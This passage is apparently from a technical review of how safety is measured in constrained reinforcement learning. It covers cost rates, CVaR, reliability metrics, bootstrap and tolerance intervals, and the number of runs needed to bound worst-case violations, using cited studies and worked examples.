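An episode's total cost can look low because the episode was short. Suppose one robot breaks the speed limit on every step and falls over after 20 steps. Its cost is 20, which is within the cost limit of 25. Another robot stays upright for 1,000 steps and goes too fast in 30 of them. Its cost is 30, so it fails, although it was unsafe 3% of the time and the first robot was unsafe all the time.

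Eckel and colleagues found this pattern on Hopper, the only one of their tasks in which episodes can end early. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost curve than SAC-LB but much shorter episodes. TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC, which accounts for each episode's length, was 0.85, higher than SAC-LB's 0.76. Eckel and colleagues take this as proof that SAC-LB explored more safely in that phase.

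The argument about episode length is right, but the two EMCC values are weak evidence for the conclusion. TRPO-Lagrangian collected ten episodes per rollout on Hopper and SAC-LB collected one, which could easily account for a difference of 0.09. The Safety Gym cost rate is a simpler remedy. It divides total cost by the number of steps taken, so it is 1.0 for the robot that falls and 0.03 for the one that stays upright. Eckel and colleagues report it only for all of training, where it was 0.17 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.73 for SAC-LB. EMCC ranks the two algorithms in the same order in the second and last thirds. A cost rate for the first third alone would be a better test of their claim.

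Some experiments end every episode at the first violation. *Skill-based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Risk Planning* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) does this with four simulated robots, for which a violation means falling over or hitting the ground with the head. Each episode can then add at most one violation to the count, and all algorithms train for one million steps. This makes the count easy to interpret but hides how long a violation would have lasted.

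A low violation count still needs to be read together with the reward. CPQ, one of the algorithms compared, had few violations but never learned the tasks properly. Zhang and Guo therefore plot reward against the number of violations so far, which makes such failures visible. They also divide the reward per step by the number of violations, but this ratio can hide the same failures, because an algorithm that gets little reward can still have a high ratio if it has few enough violations. On Ant, SMBPO had the highest ratio, 28.7 compared with 23.5 for Zhang and Guo's own method, although they describe SMBPO as failing to learn a good policy there.

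### One spike under every measure

The invented example shows how sensitive each measure is to a brief violation. The table compares the affected run with the same run without the bad epoch. It assumes 1,000-step episodes with all unsafe steps consecutive, and treats each epoch as one rollout.

| Measure | Without the bad epoch | With the bad epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rate | 0.0150 | 0.0150 |
| Cumulative violation | 0 | 0.0012 |
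| Violation frequency after the first 30% | 0 | 0.14% |
| Time to safety | No violation | 1 epoch |
| EMCC, middle third | 0.015 | 0.021 |
| Highest epoch mean | 15 | 55 |
| Highest episode cost | 15 | 215 |

The EMCC is designed to pick out the worst stretches, but it barely changes because 32 of the 33 rollouts in the top tenth of the middle third are ordinary. The time to safety is one epoch, which looks like excellent control. Only the two maxima make the spike obvious.

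Maxima have their own weakness because they grow with the amount of data. The earlier section on smoothing described a policy with a constant expected cost of 15, whose epoch means vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10. If this variation follows a bell curve, the highest of 100 epoch means will typically be about 40, and the highest of 1,000 will be about 48. This policy never breaks the constraint, but its maximum comes close to the real spike's 55 and looks worse the longer training runs. The maximum is also the same whether one epoch reached 55 or 400 did. Reporting the number of epochs over the limit alongside the maximum would distinguish these cases, and stating how many episodes went into each epoch mean would help readers judge how much of the peak could be noise.

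## Tail measures: worst episodes, worst drops and worst runs

A run's highest episode cost reveals a brief spike, but it depends on a single episode and tends to rise as the number of episodes grows. An average over the worst few per cent of episodes is steadier. Such averages come from finance, where they describe an investor's worst losses. Reinforcement-learning researchers now apply them to bad episodes, sudden drops in performance and failed training runs.

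### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Sort a policy's test episodes from the highest cost to the lowest, and keep the worst share $\alpha$, such as the worst 10%. The value at risk (VaR) is the lowest cost in this group, and the conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the group's average. If the sorted costs are $C_{(1)} \ge C_{(2)} \ge \dots \ge C_{(n)}$ and the group contains $k = \alpha n$ episodes, then

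$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = C_{(k)}, \qquad \text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} C_{(i)} .$$

The earlier policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes and 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, while its VaR and CVaR for the worst 10% are both 100. If one of the bad episodes had cost 1,000, the VaR would still be 100 but the CVaR would be 190. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall* (another name for CVaR), object that VaR ignores the size of losses beyond its threshold.

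They also object that the VaR of two risks combined can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Suppose each of two independent hazards adds 100 to the cost in 4% of episodes. For the worst 5% of episodes, each hazard alone has a VaR of 0. Together they affect 7.8% of episodes, so the combined VaR is 100. The combined CVaR can never exceed the sum of the separate CVaRs. In this example, it is about 103, and each hazard alone has a CVaR of 80.

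The worst episodes are in the low tail for rewards but the high tail for costs, so anyone who feeds costs into a program written for rewards will get the average of the safest episodes. The notation for the tail also varies. Tetteh and Fleming write 0.1 for the worst 10%, whereas Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, write 95 for the worst 5%.

Readers can check a published CVaR against the mean. It cannot be lower than the mean, and if costs are never negative, it cannot exceed the mean divided by $\alpha$, the fraction of episodes counted as worst. On a task where a robot pushes a box past hazards, Tetteh and Fleming report a mean cost of 20 and a CVaR of 204 for the worst tenth of episodes. That ratio of 10.2 is above the maximum of 10, so the excess must come from rounding the mean, and practically all of the policy's cost came from that tenth of episodes.

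CVaR can also reveal severity that a count of safe episodes misses. Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in the robot task described at the start. With one hazard, 90% of episodes met the limit of 25 and the worst tenth averaged 40.9. With two, 94% met it but the worst tenth averaged 116.2, so the six unsafe episodes averaged at least 177. Each setting had only one training run, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of hazards, but it shows that one policy can fail less often than another and much more severely.

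### How the tail share changes the result

In the invented example, the affected run has 20,000 episodes. Four of them cost 215 and the rest cost 15.

| Episodes included | Number | Average cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20,000 | 15.04 |
| Worst 10% | 2,000 | 15.4 |
| Worst 5% | 1,000 | 15.8 |
| Worst 1% | 200 | 19 |
| Worst 0.4% | 80 | 25 |
| Worst 0.1% | 20 | 55 |
| Worst 0.02% | 4 | 215 |

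The worst 1% of episodes look safe because 196 of the 200 are ordinary. In general, if a share $q$ of episodes each cost $H$ more than a baseline $b$, and $\alpha$ is at least $q$, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = b + \frac{q}{\alpha}H .$$

Averaging over a larger share of the worst episodes dilutes a spike, just as widening a moving average does. Here the bad episodes make up a fiftieth of the worst 1%, so only a fiftieth of their excess cost remains in the average. Pooling the five runs dilutes the spike further, and the worst 1% of all 100,000 episodes have an average cost of 15.8.

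CVaR would show this violation only if the share were below 0.4%, and nobody would know to choose such a share without having already seen the spike. Any report of CVaR should also include the maximum, which doesn't require choosing a share.

Many papers define CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the VaR. Acerbi and Tasche show that this includes too many outcomes when several tie at the VaR. For the worst 1% in the example, the VaR is 15 and every episode costs at least 15, so this definition averages the whole run and gives 15.04 instead of 19. Ties are common when episode costs count unsafe steps, because the counts are whole numbers and often zero. Sorting the episodes from highest to lowest cost and averaging the first $k$ avoids the problem.

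### Seven measures on three axes

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, applied the same idea to whole training runs. They measure the spread and risk of performance over time within a run, across runs, and across repeated trials of one fixed policy. Spread is the interquartile range (IQR), the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and risk is CVaR. Risk over time has two versions, which makes seven measures in all.

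| What varies | Spread | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Time within a run | IQR of the changes between tests, in a sliding window | CVaR of the changes; CVaR of the drawdown |
| Training runs | IQR across runs, after smoothing each run | CVaR of final performance |
| Trials of a fixed policy | IQR of the trials | CVaR of the trials |

Chan and colleagues measure sudden drops with the CVaR of the changes between tests. They subtract each test result from the next, divide by the distance between the tests, and average the worst fraction of these differences.

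A series of small drops can also add up to a large loss. The drawdown measures this by comparing performance with its best level so far. If $R_t$ is the return at test $t$, the drawdown is

$$D_t = R_t - \max_{s \le t} R_s .$$

A run that has reached a return of 30 and now earns 18 has a drawdown of −12, however slowly it declined.

For cost, a rise is bad, so the equivalent measures are the largest increases between tests and the rise above the lowest cost so far, $C_t - \min_{s \le t} C_s$. The easiest way to get both from existing software is to negate every cost and treat the result as a reward. Hugging Face distributes a package of these measures that includes upper-tail versions, which suit increases in cost. But the package defines drawdown only as a fall from the highest value, so costs still have to be negated for that measure.

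The table applies the cost versions to three invented patterns in a run of 1,000 epochs. The cost is otherwise constant.

| Pattern | Worst 5% of changes | Worst 0.1% of changes | Worst 5% of rises above the lowest cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 higher for one epoch | 0.8 | 40 | 0.8 |
| 40 higher for 15 epochs | 0.8 | 40 | 12 |
| Climbs by 1 an epoch for 40 epochs, then stays there for at least 50 | 0.8 | 1 | 40 |

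The worst 5% of changes in cost cover about 50 epochs, so a sudden jump of 40 and a slow climb of 40 look identical. Using a smaller share of the changes distinguishes the two. Measuring the rise above the lowest cost distinguishes a brief spike from a lasting one, but the brief spike hardly shows up.

Neither measure uses the cost limit. Suppose an untrained robot hardly moves and has a cost of 0, then learns the task and settles at 20. The rise is 20, although the robot never broke the limit of 25. Another run's cost might fall steadily from 60 to 40. Both measures would then be zero or lower, although the run was over the limit throughout. A safety report would also need the excess over the limit.

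### The best algorithms were not always the most reliable

Chan and colleagues tested five algorithms on simulated robots and other control tasks, running each algorithm 30 times per task for two million steps per run. They count seven tasks but list six. They also analysed existing training records for four versions of DQN on 60 Atari games, with five runs per game. They ranked the algorithms within each task and averaged the ranks, because reward scales differ between tasks.

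On the control tasks, SAC and TD3, two algorithms that learn from stored experience, had the best median performance and were about equal, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. After training, both did relatively poorly on the reliability of their fixed policies. On Atari, the DQN variant Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, another variant, but IQN scored better on many of the reliability measures.

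These results support reporting reliability separately, although they concern reward, not cost. Chan and colleagues also tuned the settings for the control tasks to maximise final performance, and other settings might have made the same algorithms steadier. Ranks also leave out the size of the differences. An algorithm gets the same rank whether its worst drops are slightly larger than those of the algorithm ranked above it or ten times larger.

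Unsmoothed curves show TD3's instability clearly. In *Stabilizing Deep Reinforcement Learning with Conservative Updates*, Tessler, Merlis and Mannor (2019) tested the policy every 1,000 steps and plotted each of five runs separately. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, TD3 found policies with the maximum score of 1,000, but later policies could be arbitrarily bad. Each point averaged 100 test episodes, so bad luck in testing is unlikely to explain the drops. A footnote in the paper notes that the usual smoothing hides such variation within runs.

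The remedy from Tessler and colleagues was to keep the old policy as the target for learning until tests showed, with a chosen level of confidence, that a new one was better. This method was steadier than plain TD3 throughout training, as measured by the spread of changes over time. It also beat plain TD3 on the CVaR of those changes, but a cruder method that kept the policy with the highest test average did about as well. The researchers found this surprising because lucky tests bias that average upwards.

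### Gaps in the training measures

Several of Chan and colleagues' measures would miss the spike in the worked example. Their definition of risk across runs uses only final performance, and all five runs end at a cost of 15. They also recommend calculating this measure at several points in training, which would help if one of those points fell on epoch 637.

The spread across runs also fails to show brief violations. Chan and colleagues first smooth each run to remove rapid variation, which they measure separately. Even without smoothing, the five costs of 15, 15, 15, 15 and 55 have an IQR of zero, because it excludes the top and bottom quarters. The IQR of changes over time is also zero in any long window, since only two changes in the run differ from zero. Chan and colleagues chose spread measures that resist outliers and used CVaR for the extremes, so a paper that reports only the spread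 measures omits the one that covers brief violations.

Some averaging happens before any measure is calculated. The training curves for the control tasks averaged returns over recent episodes, and each point on the Atari curves averaged the episodes in a million frames of play. For measures taken at several points in training, the published comparison covers only the last third, because the results for all three thirds were very similar. This is a sensible way to shorten a paper about typical reliability, but it would leave out an early spike in one run.

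The drawdown also tends to grow when researchers test the policy more often, because they are then more likely to catch both a peak and the low point after it. Chan and colleagues therefore advise comparing drawdowns only between experiments with the same testing frequency. They say testing frequency does not bias their other measures as long as performance has no cyclical patterns.

Lagrangian methods often produce such cycles. If the cost swings between 5 and 35 every 20 epochs and tests are also 20 epochs apart, every test falls at the same point in the cycle and the measured cost doesn't change. Brief spikes cause problems even without a cycle. If tests are ten epochs apart and one does catch the spike in the example, dividing the rise of 40 by the ten-epoch gap gives 4 per epoch.

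### Noise, maxima and flattering shares

CVaR uses only a small part of the data, so its estimates can be very noisy. Suppose one episode in 100 has a cost of 1,000 and the others have a cost of 0. The true CVaR for the worst tenth is 100. An estimate from 100 episodes would be 0 about 37% of the time, 100 another 37%, and 200 or more the remaining 26%.

Reporting the mean instead would not remove this noise. The true mean is 10, and the same tests would give means of 0, 10, or at least 20 with the same probabilities. When a few episodes produce nearly all the cost, both measures depend on how many of those episodes the test happens to include.

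The CVaR estimate also tends to be too low. For the policy with a cost of 100 in one episode out of ten, the true CVaR for the worst tenth is 100. A test of 100 episodes sometimes contains fewer than ten bad ones, which lowers the estimate, but having more than ten cannot raise it above 100, so the estimate averages about 88.

Measuring a smaller share of the worst episodes takes more data. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) derives error bounds with terms of the form $\exp(-c\,n\,\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $n$ is the number of samples, $\varepsilon$ the error and $\alpha$ the tail share. A researcher who moved from the worst 10% to the worst 1% would need 100 times as many episodes to keep such a term the same. The bounds are guarantees for difficult cases, and many policies will need fewer episodes.

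Occasional enormous costs make expected shortfall harder to estimate. *Optimal nonparametric estimation of the expected shortfall risk* (2024) compares errors that scale as $\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/N}$ with errors that scale as $\sqrt{1/(\delta N)}$, where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of a larger error and $N$ is the sample size. The first rate requires extreme values to be very rare. The second is more than four times as large at 99% confidence. Safety Gym's costs cannot exceed 1,000 per episode, which rules out the most extreme cases, but 1,000 is still 40 times the limit of 25.

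With few runs, the CVaR across runs is hardly an average at all. Hugging Face's *rl reliability* uses the worst 5% by default and warns users who supply too few runs. Five per cent of five runs is a quarter of one run, so the result can only be the worst run. Hou and colleagues tested each policy on 20 episodes and acknowledge that their "worst 5%" is the single highest cost. Calling such a number the maximum would tell readers more. (Ranges that express how uncertain a tail estimate is belong to the discussion of interval estimates.)

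Maxima have the opposite weakness. They grow with the amount of data, so a team that tests more thoroughly may appear to have a less safe system. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the earlier formula for catching a rare violation to questions put to a language model. If one question in 1,000 crosses a danger threshold, the worst of 100 questions crosses it 10% of the time, and the worst of 1,000 crosses it 63% of the time. Two maxima are therefore comparable only if they come from the same amount of testing, and anyone who publishes a maximum should also give the number of episodes behind it.

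Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, uses this growth to predict how bad the worst case will be over much more use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used between 100 and 1,000 test questions to forecast the worst risk among 10,000 to 90,000 questions. Its method had an average log error of 1.67, compared with 2.37 for a simpler method. If these are natural logarithms, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about five. That is accurate enough to help plan how much to test, but far too rough to certify that a limit will hold.

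Authors can still choose a share that flatters their method. According to Tetteh and Fleming, earlier work on similar robot tasks reported the worst 50% and the worst 25%. The policy with a cost of 100 in a tenth of its episodes has a CVaR of 20 for the worst half, which is below a limit of 25. Its CVaR is 40 for the worst quarter and 100 for the worst tenth. Researchers can avoid suspicion by fixing the share before the experiment or by publishing a table like the one above for several shares. They can also base the share on how the robot will be deployed. If it will do ten tasks a day, its worst 10% describes roughly one task a day, and its worst 0.1% describes one task every hundred days.

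### Worst cases in simulated cyber defence

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) used several of Chan and colleagues' measures to compare conventional and sparse reward schemes for a system that defends a computer network. Conventional schemes combine many penalties for compromised machines and some defensive actions. Sparse schemes give a reward or penalty only in a few situations, such as when no machine is compromised.

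In the network simulators that Bates and colleagues use, the attacker and the defender each act once per time step, and the usual score is based only on the network's state at the end of the step. An attacker could take over a machine and lose it again within the step without affecting the score. Bates and colleagues therefore count the compromised machines both during and at the end of each step, and use the higher number.

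For each scheme, they trained 25 policies and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. The table shows the average number of compromised machines for four of the schemes, overall and in the worst 5%. Yawning Titan is a simple simulator with networks of 2 to 50 machines, and MiniCAGE models a more realistic company network.

| Reward scheme | Yawning Titan, mean | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
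|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward when no machine is compromised | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
| The same, plus a penalty for the worst outcome | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Penalty for the worst outcome only | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Conventional | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, the schemes rank in the same order by their worst 5% as by their means. This isn't true in MiniCAGE, where the scheme with the best mean, 1.29, has a worst-case figure of 3.11. The conventional scheme has a slightly higher mean but a much better worst case of 2.02. Bates and colleagues conclude that well-chosen sparse rewards produce lower-risk policies. Their Yawning Titan results support that, but on this measure the MiniCAGE results do not.

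A reasonable counterargument is that machines differ in importance. With the conventional scheme, the attacker gained privileged access to machines in the company's central network 21.8 times per episode, compared with 1.3 times for the scheme with the best mean. But successful attacks on the most important server were more frequent with the sparse scheme, at 0.28 per episode compared with 0.03. A tail measure has the same weaknesses as the score it averages.

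In an appendix covering defenders with fewer actions, two worst-case figures are lower than the corresponding means (4.99 against 5.11, and 9.43 against 9.55), which is impossible if both describe the same episodes. The paper's formula applies CVaR to mean returns, while the text describes applying it to repeated trials, so it is unclear how much averaging was done before CVaR was applied. The score is also an average over the steps of an episode, so an episode with ten machines compromised for five steps and one for the other 95 would score only 1.45.

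Bates and colleagues recommend reporting CVaR and the spread across runs alongside average rewards. The advice is good despite the problems in their own figures, because the MiniCAGE means alone would have shown no disadvantage to the two sparse schemes that reward an uncompromised network.

### Training against the tail

Bates and colleagues used CVaR only to measure finished policies. An algorithm can also train against it, by penalising the worst outcomes instead of the average. A study can do either without the other. For example, Tetteh and Fleming point to a method that adjusts its penalty according to CVaR but whose main results give only mean costs, so readers can't tell whether the tail improved. Training and testing can also apply CVaR to different quantities. During training, an algorithm often predicts future costs from a particular state and gives later costs less weight, while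 a test adds up all the costs in an episode with equal weight.

Hou and colleagues compared seven algorithms, some trained on mean cost and some on the tail, across five tasks. Of the 175 final policies, 18 (about one in ten) met the cost limit on average but exceeded it in their worst test episode. The experiments deliberately included occasional cost spikes, so this share is not an estimate for ordinary tasks.

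Training to reduce tail cost did not reliably lower worst-case cost. On Ant, WCSAC, which penalises predicted tail cost, had a worst-case cost of 4.44 per step, compared with 0.54 for the Lagrangian version of PPO, which controls only mean cost. On Hopper, WCSAC did better, at 0.016 compared with 0.099. Hou and colleagues wrote their own version of WCSAC and did not tune every method for every task, so the Ant result may partly reflect poor settings.

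Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints on the robot navigation task, including two that used CVaR directly. As the penalties grew, the robot's return fell towards zero, but the average over the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. No policy they tested brought that average under the limit of 25. They suggest that hazards may lie in places the robot has to pass through, which would make it hard to penalise danger without also penalising the task.

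Results were better in simulated walking and running. The researchers' CVaR-based method kept the worst tenth within the limit in every run on three of four tasks. But a version that penalised the mean predicted cost did just as well on the two tasks where they tried it. In single-run comparisons, ordinary Lagrangian SAC also met the tail limit on both of those tasks after they lowered its target for mean cost from 25 to 10 or 5. A stricter limit on the mean may be enough where safe behaviour still earns a high reward, but confirming this requires measuring the tail.

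Very rare spikes are especially hard to train against. Hou and colleagues note that the training signal from sampled episodes can become noisier in proportion to $1/\alpha$. The worst 10% of a 30-episode batch is three episodes. In the worked example, the full spike showed up only in the worst 0.02%, and a batch would need 5,000 episodes for that tail to contain one episode.

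## Interval estimates: what a few runs can and cannot rule out

A safety table based on five training runs describes five policies. Another five seeds would produce different policies and perhaps a different conclusion. An interval estimate gives a range for how much a result might vary across seeds. With few runs, that range can be very wide or misleadingly narrow.

### Atari games with 100 runs each

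Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much published results depend on luck. They used Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows an algorithm only two to three hours of play on each of 26 video games. Most papers on it had used three or five runs per game, but Agarwal and colleagues trained several published algorithms 100 times each on every game. They then repeatedly drew small groups of those runs to see what a typical paper might have reported.

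The results varied widely. Papers on this benchmark usually report the median score across games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an average human scores 1. Some published medians were far above or below what more runs would give. The algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although its published median was lower. With medians, it took 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement.

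An interval for the difference between two algorithms shows this uncertainty. With five runs, the interval for the advantage of one algorithm, SPR, over another, DrQ, ran from −0.09 to 0.18, so either could have been better. SPR's lead over a third algorithm, DER, was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but further runs showed that it was real. Similarly, a safety paper that finds "no significant increase" in violations with five runs may have had too few runs to detect one.

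### The bootstrap

Agarwal and colleagues calculate their intervals with the bootstrap. A computer draws $n$ results at random from the original $n$, with repeats allowed, and calculates the summary. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the summaries form the interval. In the invented example, the five runs have costs of 15, 15, 15, 15 and 55 in epoch 637. About a third of the redrawn samples leave out the 55 and about 6% contain it three or more times, so the interval for the mean is 15 to 39.

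The bootstrap can only reuse results the team already has. If 5% of an algorithm's runs fail badly, a set of five runs contains no failure 77% of the time, and resampling them will never produce one. If all five runs have a cost of 15, the bootstrap interval is 15 to 15.

Bootstrap intervals need fewer runs per task when they pool several tasks. Agarwal and colleagues resample the runs separately within each game and then calculate one summary for all 26 games, so each interval uses 26 times as many results as an interval for one game. These intervals were reliable with about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. Intervals for the mean score on a single game needed at least 20 to 30 runs, and for many games even 30 was too few. Safety questions are often about a single task, where the bootstrap needs more runs.

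Other methods have the same difficulty. Patterson and colleagues calculated several kinds of confidence interval for the ten PuddleWorld runs described earlier, which included none of DQN's rare failures. Four of the intervals missed the true mean, while a more conservative one, based on Bernstein's inequality, contained it. But that method needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, while the bootstrap needed 30.

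### The interquartile mean and the outlier

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend replacing the mean and the median with the interquartile mean (IQM), taken over all runs on all tasks. This makes sense for reward. A few games with very high scores can dominate the mean, while the median doesn't change even if scores on nearly half of the games are zero. The IQM avoids both problems, and it gives narrower intervals than the median and is less biased with few runs. For SPR, the expected median differed by 0.05 between small and large numbers of runs, while the expected IQM differed by only 0.006.

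When a metric measures safety violations, the runs that the IQM discards may be the ones that matter. In one task from *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, a simulated quadcopter has to fly a loop whose top is above a ceiling it must not cross. The ten policies trained with constrained policy optimisation (CPO) were safe in 70.0% of test episodes, but the IQM of their safety rates was 83.3%. These figures are consistent with seven policies that were always safe and three that never were. Dropping two policies from each end would remove two of the three failures and leave five safe policies out of six, or 83.3%. On the same task, a version of SAC with a large penalty for violations had an IQM of 100%, although it crossed the ceiling in some episodes.

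The interval around an IQM may still show a problem that the IQM itself leaves out, but only when there are few runs. If one run has a cost of 55 and all the others have a cost of 15, the upper end of the bootstrap interval for the IQM is 41.7 with five runs. With ten it is 21.7, which is under the limit of 25, and with twenty it is 15. The interval narrows around the typical run, as it should, and by twenty runs the single bad run no longer affects it.

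This disagreement is mostly about purpose. Patterson and colleagues report that the IQM's proponents designed it to combine results from games of very different difficulty. A paper could reasonably compare rewards by IQM and report cost with a measure that includes every run.

The "optimality gap" defined by Agarwal and colleagues can be adapted to measure cost violations. It is the average amount by which runs fall short of a target score, with runs above the target counting as zero. The equivalent for cost is the average excess over the limit, with runs below the limit counting as zero. In epoch 637 that is (55 − 25) / 5 = 6, because the other four runs count as zero and cannot offset the one that exceeded the limit.

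### Performance profiles

A performance profile plots the whole set of results. For $M$ tasks with $N$ runs each, it shows the share of runs whose score $x_{m,n}$ is above each possible value $\tau$:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau] .$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For the five costs in epoch 637, the profile is 100% up to a cost of 15, 20% from 15 to 55, and zero above 55. Its height at the limit of 25 is the share of runs in violation, 20%. The area under the curve to the right of 25 is the average excess, 0.2 × 30 = 6.

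Agarwal and colleagues value the profile partly because a single extreme run can change its height by at most $1/(MN)$. Like the IQM, the profile resists outliers, but it still shows them on the plot. If the bad run had a cost of 1,000, the curve would be no higher, but it would extend to 1,000 before reaching zero.

The tail can still be hard to see, because with eight tasks and five runs each, one bad run produces a tail only 2.5% high. Agarwal and colleagues also offer a version of the plot that stretches the horizontal axis where most runs lie and compresses it elsewhere. This makes typical differences between algorithms clearer, but it would compress the gap between 15 and 55, the most important part of a cost profile. Costs from tasks with different limits also need to be divided by those limits before pooling.

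A profile of final costs would still miss the spike in the example, but scoring each run by its highest epoch mean would show the 55.

### Confidence intervals and tolerance intervals

Patterson and colleagues separate two kinds of range that look alike on a plot. A confidence interval expresses uncertainty about a summary such as the mean. If the $n$ results have mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ and roughly follow a bell curve, the usual interval is

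$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

The multiplier $t$ for 95% confidence is 4.3 with three runs, 2.3 with ten and close to 2 with many. The interval's width is also divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks towards zero as the team adds runs.

A tolerance interval is a range meant to contain a stated share of individual runs, such as 90%, with stated confidence. More runs make the interval more accurate, but it never shrinks below the real spread of the runs.

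Suppose the final costs of an algorithm's runs follow a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 10. After 100 runs, the confidence interval for the mean is about 18 to 22, which is below the limit of 25. Yet 31% of the runs have a cost above 25. A reader who mistakes the interval for the range of the runs would conclude that violations are almost impossible.

Paul and Nema (2023), in *Understanding the effect of varying amounts of replay per step*, plotted both confidence intervals and tolerance intervals from the same data. They trained DQN on Mountain Car 30 times for each of several amounts of replay, the number of times per step that the algorithm learns from stored experience. They left the curves unsmoothed because a running average would hide variation. The confidence intervals showed that more replay made the estimate of the mean more certain. The tolerance intervals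 showed that the worst runs also improved, which matters more for safety.

Paul and Nema state that their tolerance intervals contain at least 90% of runs with 95% confidence, whatever the distribution. Thirty runs are too few for that. The widest interval available is the one from the lowest run to the highest, and it contains at least a share $\beta$ of all possible runs with confidence

$$1 - n\beta^{\,n-1} + (n-1)\beta^{\,n} .$$

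With $n = 30$ independent runs, the range from the lowest to the highest result has an 82% chance of covering at least a fraction $\beta = 0.9$ of the distribution of results. Raising that chance to 95% takes 46 runs. The comparison between amounts of replay still holds, since every setting had the same number of runs.

### Bands drawn point by point

Software usually calculates a learning curve's interval separately at each point, as Agarwal and colleagues and Patterson and colleagues do for their bands. Each point then has a 95% chance of being covered, but the chance that the band covers the whole curve is lower. For 20 points far enough apart to be independent, the chance that the band covers all of them is 0.95^20, or 36%. Results at neighbouring epochs are correlated, so the chance for a whole curve depends on how quickly the cost varies.

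With few runs, a confidence band wide enough to cover the whole curve is too wide to be useful. For 1,000 epochs, a simple correction requires 99.995% confidence at each epoch. With five runs, that raises the multiplier $t$ from 2.8 to about 18.5.

Even a tolerance band can miss brief spikes. Suppose every run of an algorithm spikes once, at a random one of its 1,000 epochs. At any given epoch, only about one run in 1,000 is spiking, so a band that correctly contains 90% of the runs at each epoch can stay flat at 15 even though every run broke the limit.

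The remedy is to reduce each run to one number, such as its highest epoch mean or its count of epochs over the limit, before calculating any interval. An interval over those numbers describes whole runs, so it doesn't matter when each spike happened.

### How many runs the worst case needs

With one cost per run, the simplest tolerance limit is the highest cost observed. Let $c$ be the cost that only 5% of all possible runs exceed. The highest cost in $n$ runs is below $c$ only if all $n$ costs are, which has probability $0.95^n$. In general, the highest cost in $n$ runs bounds a share $P$ of all possible runs with confidence $1 - P^n$. Bounding 95% of runs with 95% confidence requires $0.95^n$ to be at most 0.05, which takes 59 runs. Bounding 90% of runs with the same confidence takes 29.

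| Number of runs | Share of all runs that the worst one bounds, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the highest epoch mean stays under 25 in all five runs, the data are still compatible with an algorithm that breaks the limit in up to 45% of its runs.

The calculation goes back to the statistician Samuel Wilks in 1941. According to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017), Germany's nuclear safety institute brought it into reactor safety at the beginning of the 1990s, where each "run" is a slow computer simulation of an accident. The method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but its limit must be one of the observed values, so *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) criticises its limits as often more extreme than necessary.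 For example, a team with 92 runs must still use the worst one, which gives 99% confidence when it wanted only 95%. With 93 or more runs, it can use the second-worst, which depends less on a single extreme result.

Reactor specialists have also warned against reading too much into the 95/95 rule. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, point out that repeating the set of runs can easily give a higher limit. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated sets of 59 runs. About half the time, the worst value in a set exceeded that of the set before it. The paper adds that the rule does not exclude rare violations. Up to 5% of runs may still exceed the observed worst case, and the calculation does not limit by how much.

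Pál and Makai also note that the formula changes when more than one quantity has a limit. Bounding two quantities at once, with the same share and confidence, takes 93 runs instead of 59.

### When no violation appears

The earlier formula for the chance that $n$ independent episodes are all clean, $(1-p)^n$, also gives an upper bound on the violation rate $p$ after a clean test. The largest $p$ that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time satisfies

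$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

The 3 in the 3/n upper bound comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. At 95% confidence, the violation rate could still be as high as about 3% after 100 episodes without a violation, and 0.3% after 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The approximation is good above about 30 episodes. With ten, it gives an upper bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

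Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when no patient in a trial suffers a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to accept such a result only after asking how thorough the methods for detecting harm were, and how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. Both questions also apply to reinforcement learning, where researchers may record only mean costs or cut test episodes short.

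### Ten seeds and 10,000 episodes

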